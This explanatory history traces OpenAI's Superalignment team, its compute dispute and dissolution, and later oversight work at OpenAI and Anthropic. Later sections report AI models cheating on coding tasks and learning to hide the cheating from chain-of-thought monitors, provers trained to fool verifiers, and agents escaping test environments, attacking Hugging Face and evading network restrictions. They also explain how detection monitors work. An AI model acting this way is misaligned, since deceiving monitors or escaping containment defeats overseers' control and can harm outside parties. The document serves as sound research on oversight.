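Sutskever explained his reasons in May 2026, when he testified at the trial of a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its early funders. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he had considered acting against Altman for at least a year before the vote. At the board's request, he compiled 52 pages of evidence that he believed showed Altman lied persistently and set executives against each other. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Murati,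 who was chief technology officer at the time of the vote, testified that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's current chairman, testified that Altman had been forthright with him and the other directors.

Sutskever was already thinking about removing Altman when OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, so the team depended from its first day on a troubled relationship between two executives. None of his stated reasons for removing Altman concerned the team's experiments or its compute.

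After Thanksgiving, Sutskever had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it, according to people familiar with the work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for the Fortune report *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said this left Leike in charge alone, and denied reports that Sutskever had led the team remotely after the crisis. They also said the team had lost the only member with enough influence inside the company to argue successfully for the team's compute.

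### From the first departures to the dissolution

Several safety researchers left before Leike did. William Saunders, who had worked on the critique models, resigned early in 2024. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a coauthor of the weak-to-strong paper, reportedly for leaking information (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). He has disputed that he leaked anything sensitive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance rather than Superalignment, quit in April because he no longer trusted the company's leaders to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI) responsibly. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

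On May 13, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could converse in a lifelike voice. Sutskever announced the next day that he was leaving, and Leike posted "I resigned" within hours. On May 17, Leike publicly explained his decision, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into the company's broader research. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them.

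The order of events helps show what caused the dissolution. Kahn dates Leike's resignation to the Friday, but Hetzner had quoted the resignation post on the Wednesday, so Leike resigned at least two days before the news about the team. OpenAI said at the time that it had begun moving the team's members to other projects weeks earlier. If so, the dissolution was under way before either leader announced his departure. But OpenAI had a reason to present the change as planned, and Kahn reported that it told the remaining staff only after Leike had resigned.

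The timing of the GPT-4o launch is weak evidence, because companies plan launches long in advance and Leike did not name GPT-4o when he complained about products.

### The compute requests

Kahn's account of the compute dispute is based on about six anonymous sources. They said that OpenAI gave teams a regular compute budget, which it reassessed every quarter, and that researchers could request extra "flex" capacity for new projects between reviews. According to the sources, the Superalignment team's regular budget was far below 20%, and company leaders routinely turned down its flex requests.

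Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and other executives, including Murati, took part in the decisions. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Neither OpenAI nor the two executives responded to Kahn's questions.

Nobody gave Kahn a figure for the compute the team did receive, but a 2026 New Yorker investigation, as summarized by Tech Brew, found that its share was only about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. This fits what Kahn's sources said, but it may not be independent confirmation, because few people knew the team's budget and the same people may have spoken to both publications.

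The reported trial testimony of Sutskever, former director Natasha McCauley and former safety employee Rosie Campbell included no figure for the team's compute. The best public figures therefore still come from journalists' sources, not from sworn statements or company records.

### What 20% could have meant

OpenAI had promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, over four years. One source told Kahn that the company never explained to the team how to calculate the 20%, and listed several possible readings. The table below shows three of them, as percentages of what the secured compute could do in one year. The 2% for the early years in the last row is an illustrative figure.

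| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

The team lasted only about 10 months, so the compute it received can be compared only with what each reading required in the first year. An allotment of 1% to 2% would be at most a tenth of what the first reading required and at most two-fifths of what the second required. It could satisfy the third reading, under which most of the compute was not due until 2026 or 2027, and OpenAI could say that it had not yet broken the promise when it dissolved the team.

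For the same reason, the statement that the team never came close to 20% is weaker evidence than it seems. Under the second reading, the team's full share would have been 5%, so its members could truthfully have said this even if the team had received all of it.

Two other details make the shortfall hard to measure. OpenAI's compute supply was growing, so 1% to 2% of what it had in early 2024 would have been a larger share of what it had secured by July 2023. Work by other teams could also count toward the pledge, but OpenAI never published what it counted.

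The refused requests for compute are better evidence that something was wrong, because they don't depend on how anyone reads the pledge. Leike had wanted to know within two years which techniques would work. Holding back most of the compute until the fourth year would have made sense for training a finished automated researcher, but not for the experiments meant to show how to build one. If OpenAI's leaders had always intended to provide the compute late, they could have told the team.

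### What Leike and OpenAI said

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He was more restrained about compute than Kahn's sources. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get it over the previous few months and that the research had become harder and harder to do, but he didn't say that OpenAI had broken the 20% pledge.

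Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They called for rigorous testing, a "very tight feedback loop," and harmony between safety and capabilities. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical methods for making future models safe. The reply didn't address the compute requests.

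The Superalignment team's best-known work was a large set of experiments on existing models, so the contrast between testing and theory doesn't describe the team very well. It differed from OpenAI's other safety groups in studying how to supervise systems that did not exist yet. Altman and Brockman could have sincerely believed that studying the next model was the best preparation for later ones, though that approach also helps with releasing the next model.

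According to Tech Brew, Altman later said in an interview for the New Yorker investigation that he didn't feel in tune with much of traditional AI safety, and that OpenAI would still run safety projects, or at least "safety-adjacent" ones. He said this about two years after the dissolution, so it is only weak evidence of what he thought in 2024, though it does go against the interests of a company that wants regulators and employees to think it takes safety seriously.

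Sutskever's farewell was friendly. He called OpenAI's progress miraculous, said he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AGI, and endorsed Altman, Brockman and Murati. In a deposition in October 2025, he said he had left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*.

The weight these statements deserve depends on what people stood to lose by speaking. Kahn reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back equity they had already earned if they criticized the company. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was removing it from its exit paperwork. Sutskever still held a stake worth about $7 billion in 2026. His praise of OpenAI's leaders in 2024 is therefore weak evidence of what he thought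 of them, and his testimony against Altman two years later deserves more weight.

Leike's criticism deserves more weight for the same reason, but he had missed his goals and had an interest in blaming a lack of compute rather than his own plan. His account is more credible because several people described the same shortage to Kahn, although most of them probably sympathized with the team.

### Testimony about the team

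Sutskever, who had led the Superalignment team himself, testified at the 2026 trial that it had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term," according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. That qualification points to a weakness in the team's position, since more urgent work was always competing for the same chips.

Campbell belonged to a different group, AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she told the court OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products during her time there. She also worried that the directors who joined after the board crisis lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

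The Mendocino Voice also reports that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both AGI Readiness and Superalignment. The date is wrong for Superalignment, which OpenAI had dissolved in May. Courthouse News reports that Campbell left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded two safety teams, which fits the other evidence. Members of both teams could look for other jobs at the company, but Campbell found none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do.

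OpenAI's lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took enormous amounts of compute, which OpenAI obtained through deals with companies such as Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." The team wanted to study the strongest models, but OpenAI could afford to train them only by attracting investors and customers, who then needed compute too.

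The jury returned an advisory verdict for OpenAI, and the judge adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Musk had sued over OpenAI's shift from a charitable mission to profit, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its promise to the Superalignment team.

### Dissolution or merger

OpenAI's supporters could reasonably describe the end of the team as a merger. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, contrasted placing the researchers within OpenAI's main research organization with keeping them "cloistered." A separate safety team can be easy to ignore, and everyone else may treat safety as that team's job. Researchers who work alongside those training the next model learn about its problems earlier and may have a better chance of changing it. OpenAI had already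 moved alignment work on its current models to other teams.

Holmes also thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new arrangement would give safety enough priority. A team with its own leader can ask for its own compute and complain publicly if it is refused, while a researcher inside a larger group has to persuade a manager who is also responsible for improving the next model. That manager has a reason to postpone an experiment on supervising superhuman systems if it would take a month of compute and do nothing for the next release.

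The merger view has some support. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that some former Superalignment members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. So by the definitions used for all four organizations, OpenAI ended the team in May 2024 but did not immediately end all of the research.

OpenAI chose John Schulman, a co-founder who had helped write its 2022 alignment plan with Leike and Wu, to lead the remaining alignment work. The choice of such a senior researcher suggests that OpenAI wanted the work to have some standing. But Schulman was already responsible for much of the training that turned OpenAI's models into products, and the company did not give him a new Superalignment team to run.

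OpenAI also set up a committee in May to advise on safety and security decisions for all its projects. In August it added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board. Neither step replaced the team's research, since a committee can delay a release it considers unsafe but doesn't develop new ways of supervising models.

### The departures continue

Schulman left in early August, less than three months after taking over, and joined Anthropic, where Leike already worked. Schulman said he wanted to focus on alignment and do more hands-on technical work. He also said that lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving, and that the company's leaders had been committed to investing in it.

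Schulman's statement is the clearest by a departing researcher against Leike's account, and he knew how OpenAI handled alignment work after Leike left. But he was a co-founder leaving on good terms, so he had reasons to be generous. He also had never run the Superalignment team on the budget it received before May. Both men could have been telling the truth if OpenAI refused Leike's requests and then treated Schulman better.

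Kokotajlo estimated that month that about 14 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had left in 2024. His unofficial count covers several teams, so it doesn't show what share of Superalignment left. The people Goldman named include Collin Burns, who had led the weak-to-strong work; Jeffrey Wu, who had worked on the book summaries and the critique models; and Jonathan Uesato, whom Ought had once named as one of the few outsiders interested in continuing its research.

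Kokotajlo said that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up." He also said that researchers who wanted to publish work on the risks of AGI faced pressure, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. In response, an OpenAI spokesperson did not dispute Kokotajlo's numbers, but said the company was proud of its record of providing the safest and most capable AI systems, believed in its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

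These departures weaken the merger view, because a merger is supposed to move expertise into the rest of the organization. Within three months, OpenAI had lost the team's two leaders, their successor, and the leader of the team's best-known project.

### Whether a negative result ended the team

None of Leike, Altman, Brockman, Kokotajlo or Kahn's sources attributed the team's end to a failed experiment. The weak-to-strong paper had reported poor results on predicting which answers people prefer, and OpenAI's leaders presumably knew about them. The failed-experiment explanation therefore passes a hoop test, meaning it can't be ruled out on this evidence, but the evidence doesn't show that the poor results ended the team.

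OpenAI's silence about any failed experiment is stronger evidence here than such silence usually is. Leike had accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favor of products, and the accusation was widely reported. If OpenAI's leaders had concluded that his research program wasn't working, they could have defended themselves effectively by saying so, but they thanked him instead.

The compute shortage also kept the team from getting results that might have shown whether it could build an automated alignment researcher. Less than a quarter of its four years had passed, and its more ambitious ideas were on hold.

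### Whether the refusals came before the board crisis

The timing of the team's difficulties helps show whether OpenAI withheld compute because Sutskever had turned against Altman. Five of Kahn's sources said the difficulties grew worse after the crisis. Another disagreed, saying they had been there from the start.

These accounts are easier to reconcile than Kahn's description of a dispute suggests. Saying that a problem got worse implies that it already existed, so the five sources may have agreed that the team had some trouble before November. Leike's reference to "the past few months" is consistent with the problem getting worse later, but doesn't rule out earlier refusals.

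Only about four and a half months passed between the team's announcement and Altman's firing, enough time for one or two quarterly budget reviews. A new team might reasonably have needed that long to hire people and design large experiments. A few early refusals would therefore be weak evidence that OpenAI never meant to keep its promise, but refusals that continued into the following spring are harder to excuse.

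Most likely, the team was short of compute from early on and losing Sutskever made the shortage worse. If so, the crisis contributed to the shortage but did not start it. Firm dates for the refused requests would settle the matter, but nobody has published any.

### Whether the team could have outlived its leaders

The team had already lost one leader and continued without him for six months. OpenAI's earlier alignment group had also survived the departures of Amodei, Irving and Christiano, although the human debate experiments did not continue. Leike's resignation therefore didn't make the team's closure inevitable. OpenAI could have appointed Schulman, Burns or someone else to lead it.

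If Sutskever had left on good terms in November 2023 to start a company, without trying to remove Altman, the team would still have lost the person best able to get it compute. But Altman would have had less reason to distrust the group, and Leike might have found another executive to support it. Leike might then have stayed, since he attributed his resignation to disagreements over priorities, not to Sutskever's absence.

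In that case the team would probably have kept its name for longer, but it might still have struggled to get enough compute to meet its deadline. OpenAI also closed AGI Readiness later that year, and Campbell found no suitable work elsewhere in the company. This suggests that the company's leaders had lost interest in separate teams for long-term risks, and weakens any explanation that depends only on Sutskever and Leike.

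If OpenAI started moving people weeks before the resignations, as it claimed, the resignations announced in May could not have started the dissolution, though Leike's loss of influence before he resigned might have. If the claim is inaccurate, OpenAI could have dissolved the team simply because nobody was left to lead it. Kahn's account of what OpenAI told the staff is compatible with either possibility, since managers may have begun reassigning individuals before they told everyone that the team was being dissolved.

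### Commercial priorities or a breakdown of trust

Commercial pressure on OpenAI predated the Superalignment team. Early in 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, texted Altman that "sooner is best" for offering ChatGPT subscriptions and asked a couple of weeks later how many people had signed up, WIRED reported. Microsoft also invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year. OpenAI's leaders were already under this pressure when they made the 20% promise in July, so the pressure alone can't explain why they later refused the team's requests.

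It could explain the refusals if the pressure grew. By May 2024, Altman was saying that he was willing to spend billions of dollars a year pursuing AGI but had to keep the company funded. OpenAI could not train or run a product on any chip the Superalignment team was using. On this explanation, executives could have refused the team's requests without having anything against it, because they judged each time that something else was more urgent.

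A breakdown of trust, by contrast, might have led Altman and his allies to see the team after November as belonging to someone who had tried to remove him, and to refuse requests they would have approved from another group. Kahn's sources described something close to this when they said Sutskever's influence had been necessary to get compute. But influence helps in any competition for resources, so the team's losses after he left don't prove that anyone was punishing it.

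Murati's reported role in the refusals also complicates the idea that they were retaliation. Kahn's sources said she was involved in turning down the Superalignment team's requests for compute, but Reuters reported that she and Sutskever had discussed removing Altman "for a long time." If both reports are right, at least one of the people who refused the compute shared Sutskever's doubts about Altman.

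Employees also lost trust in OpenAI. Kokotajlo's concerns about the company's culture began before the board crisis, and he told Goldman that the removal of the directors most focused on AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal." Repeated refusals of compute could have had the same effect on Leike. A researcher may accept one refusal, but after several quarters of them he may conclude that the company never meant its promise. In that case, commercial priorities would have caused the loss of trust, which would have caused Leike's resignation.

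Changing beliefs about timelines explain the resignations better than they explain the dissolution. Leike wrote that OpenAI was long overdue in taking the implications of AGI seriously, and Kokotajlo thought the company was fairly close to building it and not ready. OpenAI had said in 2023 that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and when it dissolved the team, its leaders did not claim to have changed their minds. A company that agreed with prominent researchers such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who thought AGI was decades away, could have cut the team without much concern.

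On the existing record, commercial priorities were probably the reason for the early refusals, while what came after November seems to have resulted from both commercial priorities and lost trust. To separate the two causes, an outsider would need to compare the Superalignment team's requests with those of other research groups that had no product to sell. If OpenAI refused all the groups equally often, the cause was competition for chips. If it refused the Superalignment team more often than the others, but only after Altman's return, the board crisis would be the better explanation.

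## Oversight research at OpenAI after the team, 2024–2026

Within about two months after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, the team's researchers published two more papers. In one, they trained a model to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. In the other, they trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. Much of this work must have been done before May 2024, so the papers are little evidence of what OpenAI would support afterward.

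### A critic for ChatGPT's code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) extended the 2022 work on self-critiquing models to a harder and more commercial task. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that reviewed programming answers from ChatGPT's training pipeline.

A critic model is hard to train when the people rating its criticisms can't tell which ones are right. So OpenAI researchers paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT.

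OpenAI researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes on a review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than the contractors did.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Code with hidden bugs | Raters preferred model critiques to human ones over 80% of the time |
| Code with ChatGPT's own mistakes | Raters preferred model critiques 63% of the time |
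| "Flawless" answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem | Reviewers who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases |
| "Flawless" answers reviewed again without a critique | A second reviewer gave a similarly poor rating in 6% of cases |

The 63% is a better guide to ordinary use than the 80%, because most of CriticGPT's training data contained hidden bugs, as did the test behind the 80%. But people had already caught every mistake in the test behind the 63%, so it couldn't measure how much a critic helps with mistakes that people miss. The last two rows come closer to measuring that, though CriticGPT had flagged the answers in the 24% group as suspicious, so the difference between the rows is not entirely due to reviewers reading its critiques.

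CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques were more likely both to find the real bug and to invent one. The researchers controlled this by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticized.

If a short critique scores 2.0 and criticizes two passages, and a long one scores 1.4 and criticizes five, a bonus of 0.1 per passage puts the short critique ahead, 2.2 to 1.9. Raising the bonus to 0.3 puts the long one ahead, 2.9 to 2.6. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

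McAleese and colleagues did not know which bonus would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole training process for each setting. For the same reason, they did not test whether better reviews led to a model that wrote better code. CriticGPT also reviewed only one block of code at a time, usually a short one, so it could not have found a module that copies passwords in a program of a million lines.

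### Solutions a smaller model can check

In the second project, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024) tried to make a model's work easier to check. They trained a large model, the prover, to solve grade-school math problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could follow. The verifier stood in for a human checker.

The researchers rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a helpful role and wrong ones when it played a sneaky role. Giving the kind of solution its role called for always counted for more than being convincing, so a sneaky prover earned more for a wrong solution that the verifier rated at 10% than for a correct one rated at 90%. In each round, the researchers trained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, then trained the prover against the new verifier.

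They wanted the game to satisfy two conditions:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover always writes a correct solution, and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

In an idealized version of the game, the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover can respond in any way. Kirchner and colleagues proved that the two conditions hold exactly when the game is in equilibrium, meaning neither player could gain by changing strategy. Real neural networks satisfy the conditions only approximately.

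The verifier became harder to fool as training went on. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although nobody had trained the prover on their judgments. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose mistakes grew subtler. A model trained only for correct answers was more accurate than the helpful prover, a difference the researchers called a "legibility tax," but people found that model's solutions hard to check.

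The transfer from small models to people surprised Kirchner and colleagues. It is the most useful part of the result because small models are much cheaper than human checkers. But the training relied on known correct answers, and the researchers left tasks without them for future work.

Leike co-wrote both papers while at OpenAI, according to a footnote in each. Harri Edwards and Yuri Burda, who co-wrote the prover–verifier paper, had also left. Seven other authors across the two papers have no such footnote, so not everyone who could have continued both lines of research had left, although the teams named in the footnotes, the "superalignment scalable oversight team" and the "Superalignment Games team," no longer existed.

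### The groups that followed

OpenAI still had AGI Readiness, the group Rosie Campbell belonged to. In October 2024 its leader, Miles Brundage, announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was dividing the group's members among other teams. He wanted to work independently and publish with fewer constraints.

A month earlier OpenAI had created Mission Alignment, a group of about six or seven people under Joshua Achiam, to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 and made Achiam its "chief futurist." The company called the change a routine reorganization. Neither group ran experiments on scalable oversight, so their closures are evidence about OpenAI's willingness to keep separate teams for long-term questions, not about the research itself.

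Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's main safety organization, left the company in July 2026, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head, and the organization now reported to Mia Glaese, whose job covered both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said combining the two would give safety staff an earlier say in how OpenAI builds and launches models. OpenAI's supporters had made the same argument two years earlier for merging Superalignment into the rest of research.

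### From CriticGPT to code review

OpenAI applied its critique research to Codex, its coding agent. In December 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a post on the company's alignment research blog, described an automated reviewer for Codex. Maja Trębacz, one of CriticGPT's authors, co-wrote the post.

The reviewer could search an entire codebase and run programs, which addressed CriticGPT's biggest practical limitation. OpenAI chose to let it miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that often wastes their time. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to about half of the reviewer's comments.

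That is good evidence that the comments were useful but weak evidence about safety. A reviewer tuned to stay silent when unsure may help least with subtle or deliberately hidden flaws. The programmers' reactions also can't show how much the comments would help people unable to judge them.

### Reading the model's reasoning

OpenAI's other main approach is chain-of-thought monitoring, which became practical when the company trained models to reason at length before answering. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), traced those models to an internal project called RLSlow. He recalled that its first results, in mid-2023, convinced him that he would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime. The company announced the Superalignment team at about the same time, so the monitoring method OpenAI relies on today began in capabilities work outside that team's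 plan.

In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating on coding tasks by reading its reasoning, and that this caught far more cheating than looking only at its actions. When the researchers penalized the stronger model for reasoning that mentioned cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it, so training on what the monitor finds can stop this kind of oversight from working.

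OpenAI later introduced a test called CoT-Control and found that reasoning models are poor at controlling what their chains of thought contain. The company took this as support for monitoring, since a model that has trouble controlling its written reasoning will also have trouble hiding a plan in it. Later models may be better at controlling their reasoning.

This kind of monitor has a narrower job than a judge in a debate. It can flag an agent's attempt to reach a forbidden server, which people can easily confirm. It doesn't help much when a model, without deception, produces a plan or proof with an error nobody can detect.

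### What the 2026 incidents changed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A few weeks later, OpenAI found that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability defined in OpenAI's safety rules.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and holding back its largest planned training run. It also expanded monitoring, which had covered only the work it considered riskiest, to all training and testing of its most capable models with tools and to any use of Astra with tools.

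OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a new monitoring system. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step. If they find something suspicious, a second model examines the written reasoning and actions. More thorough automated investigators can follow, and people respond at the end.

OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face incident through the system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is a weak test because OpenAI built the system in response to that incident.

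On September 20, a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

On September 28 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an "aspirational north star."

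The guidelines included a rule to protect chain-of-thought monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines said automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it. They also recommended removing tasks that reward cheating and keeping records that agents can't alter. They covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

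By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) described Control Room, a system that can stop such a job within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, combined these measures with rules for internal and public use.

These changes made oversight a condition for running experiments, which it was not in 2024. But they mostly concern containment and detection. A safety case has to rely on some method of judging what a model is doing, and requiring safety cases doesn't create a better method.

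### Staff, compute and outside assessors

OpenAI has not published how much compute it uses for oversight research. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, according to the newsletter thezvi. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI also said it was using more compute to understand how its systems reason and act.

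The only percentage available is for monitoring, which OpenAI estimated added roughly 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models. This figure is unrelated to the 20% of compute promised to Superalignment in 2023. If the monitored jobs used 30% of the company's compute, monitoring them would take another 6%. None of that would necessarily go to experiments on debate, critics or weak supervision.

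OpenAI has not published staff numbers for oversight research either, and it announced no successor to Superalignment's scalable oversight group that autumn. Instead, it brought in outside organizations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo planned to send six people to OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will assess, among other claims, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to work against the company. If Apollo finds that OpenAI couldn't, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details from its report, but not simply because the finding is unfavorable.

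Altman had promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access." Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the arrangement. Assessors could learn from employees' informal conversations whether researchers are again being refused compute, so these limits on access make it harder to judge OpenAI's priorities.

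### Whether useful work is safer

Research that helps a company release its next product naturally has supporters inside the company. A critic that catches mistakes in training data helps the people training the next model, so they have reason to give it compute and to object if it is cut. An experiment on supervising superhuman systems has few such supporters. Prover–verifier training is at an even greater disadvantage because it makes today's model less accurate, a loss known as the legibility tax.

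The record since 2024 mostly fits this explanation. Critique research led to a code reviewer that OpenAI's customers use, while the AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, which did not support a product, no longer exist.

The Preparedness team is a harder case. It assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI needs to do before a launch. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and that the company described the move as streamlining ahead of its initial public offering. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), saying that the team still existed and that the leaders responsible for each type of risk reported to Jain.

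Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. If the Financial Times is right, the work continued because it was useful to a launch, but that did not save the team. Constantin thought the drawback was that no single team had an overview of all the risks any more.

Products don't fully explain what happened to oversight work at OpenAI. Monitoring uses a lot of compute and has delayed training, but OpenAI expanded it because it couldn't safely keep training agents without it. The company also faced outside pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued it in November, alleging a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on that claim, and OpenAI had begun expanding its monitoring months before the suit.

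Another explanation is that OpenAI kept the methods that worked. CriticGPT produced good results on real data, whereas the weak-to-strong methods did poorly at predicting which answers people prefer. A method that worked well but made products worse would be the best test, and prover–verifier training comes close. If OpenAI dropped it despite its good results, that would favor usefulness to products as the explanation, but companies rarely disclose which methods they use to train their products.

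OpenAI has also funded alignment research that is not tied to a product, but outside the company. It committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which funds independent researchers.

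## Anthropic's oversight research, 2021–2026

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company trains large language models and studies how to make them safe. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest account of its early agenda. By the time it came out, the company had begun releasing its assistant, Claude.

### Why oversight was on the agenda

Anthropic worried that people might misjudge a model's answers, and that judging well might take more effort than people could spend on every example. It concluded that AI systems would have to do part of the supervising. It wrote that scaling up supervision might be the most promising way to train systems that exceed human abilities and remain safe. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, listed scalable oversight among the company's research areas in a statement to the US Senate.

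Anthropic considered oversight urgent because it thought AI might begin to transform society within a decade, and it put the chance of broadly human-level AI in that time at more than 10%. It called its research plans short-term bets that it was ready to change, and it divided its effort among oversight, interpretability and several other fields, so a disappointing experiment in one field was unlikely to end the whole program.

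In the document, Anthropic also argued that methods such as debate work only on large models, so a safety lab needs its own. Andy Matuschak, in his notes *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, objected that the company had said almost nothing about incentives. He thought its founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up AI development, and that any claim that they would resist them needed a much longer defense.

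### Constitutional AI

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, its best-known oversight method, in December 2022 and uses it as part of Claude's training. Researchers write a set of principles, and the model uses them to judge its own answers.

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbor's locked house. The model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft using a principle such as not helping with crime, and rewrites it. The researchers train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles. These choices are used to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. In the original version, people still compared answers for helpfulness, but the model's choices replaced human judgments about harm.

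The method has commercial appeal because it gives the company a better-behaved assistant with fewer paid raters. Anthropic argued that it also helps with safety by turning a small amount of careful human supervision into a large amount of AI supervision. But people can usually recognize an answer that helps a burglar, so the method's success on such cases doesn't show that it would work where nobody could tell a good answer from a bad one.

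### Getting answers from an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues designed their 2022 sandwiching experiment to study that harder situation. They gave people multiple-choice questions and let them chat with an Anthropic assistant that was often wrong. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often require specialized knowledge, and others came from QuALITY, which has reading-comprehension questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

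| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
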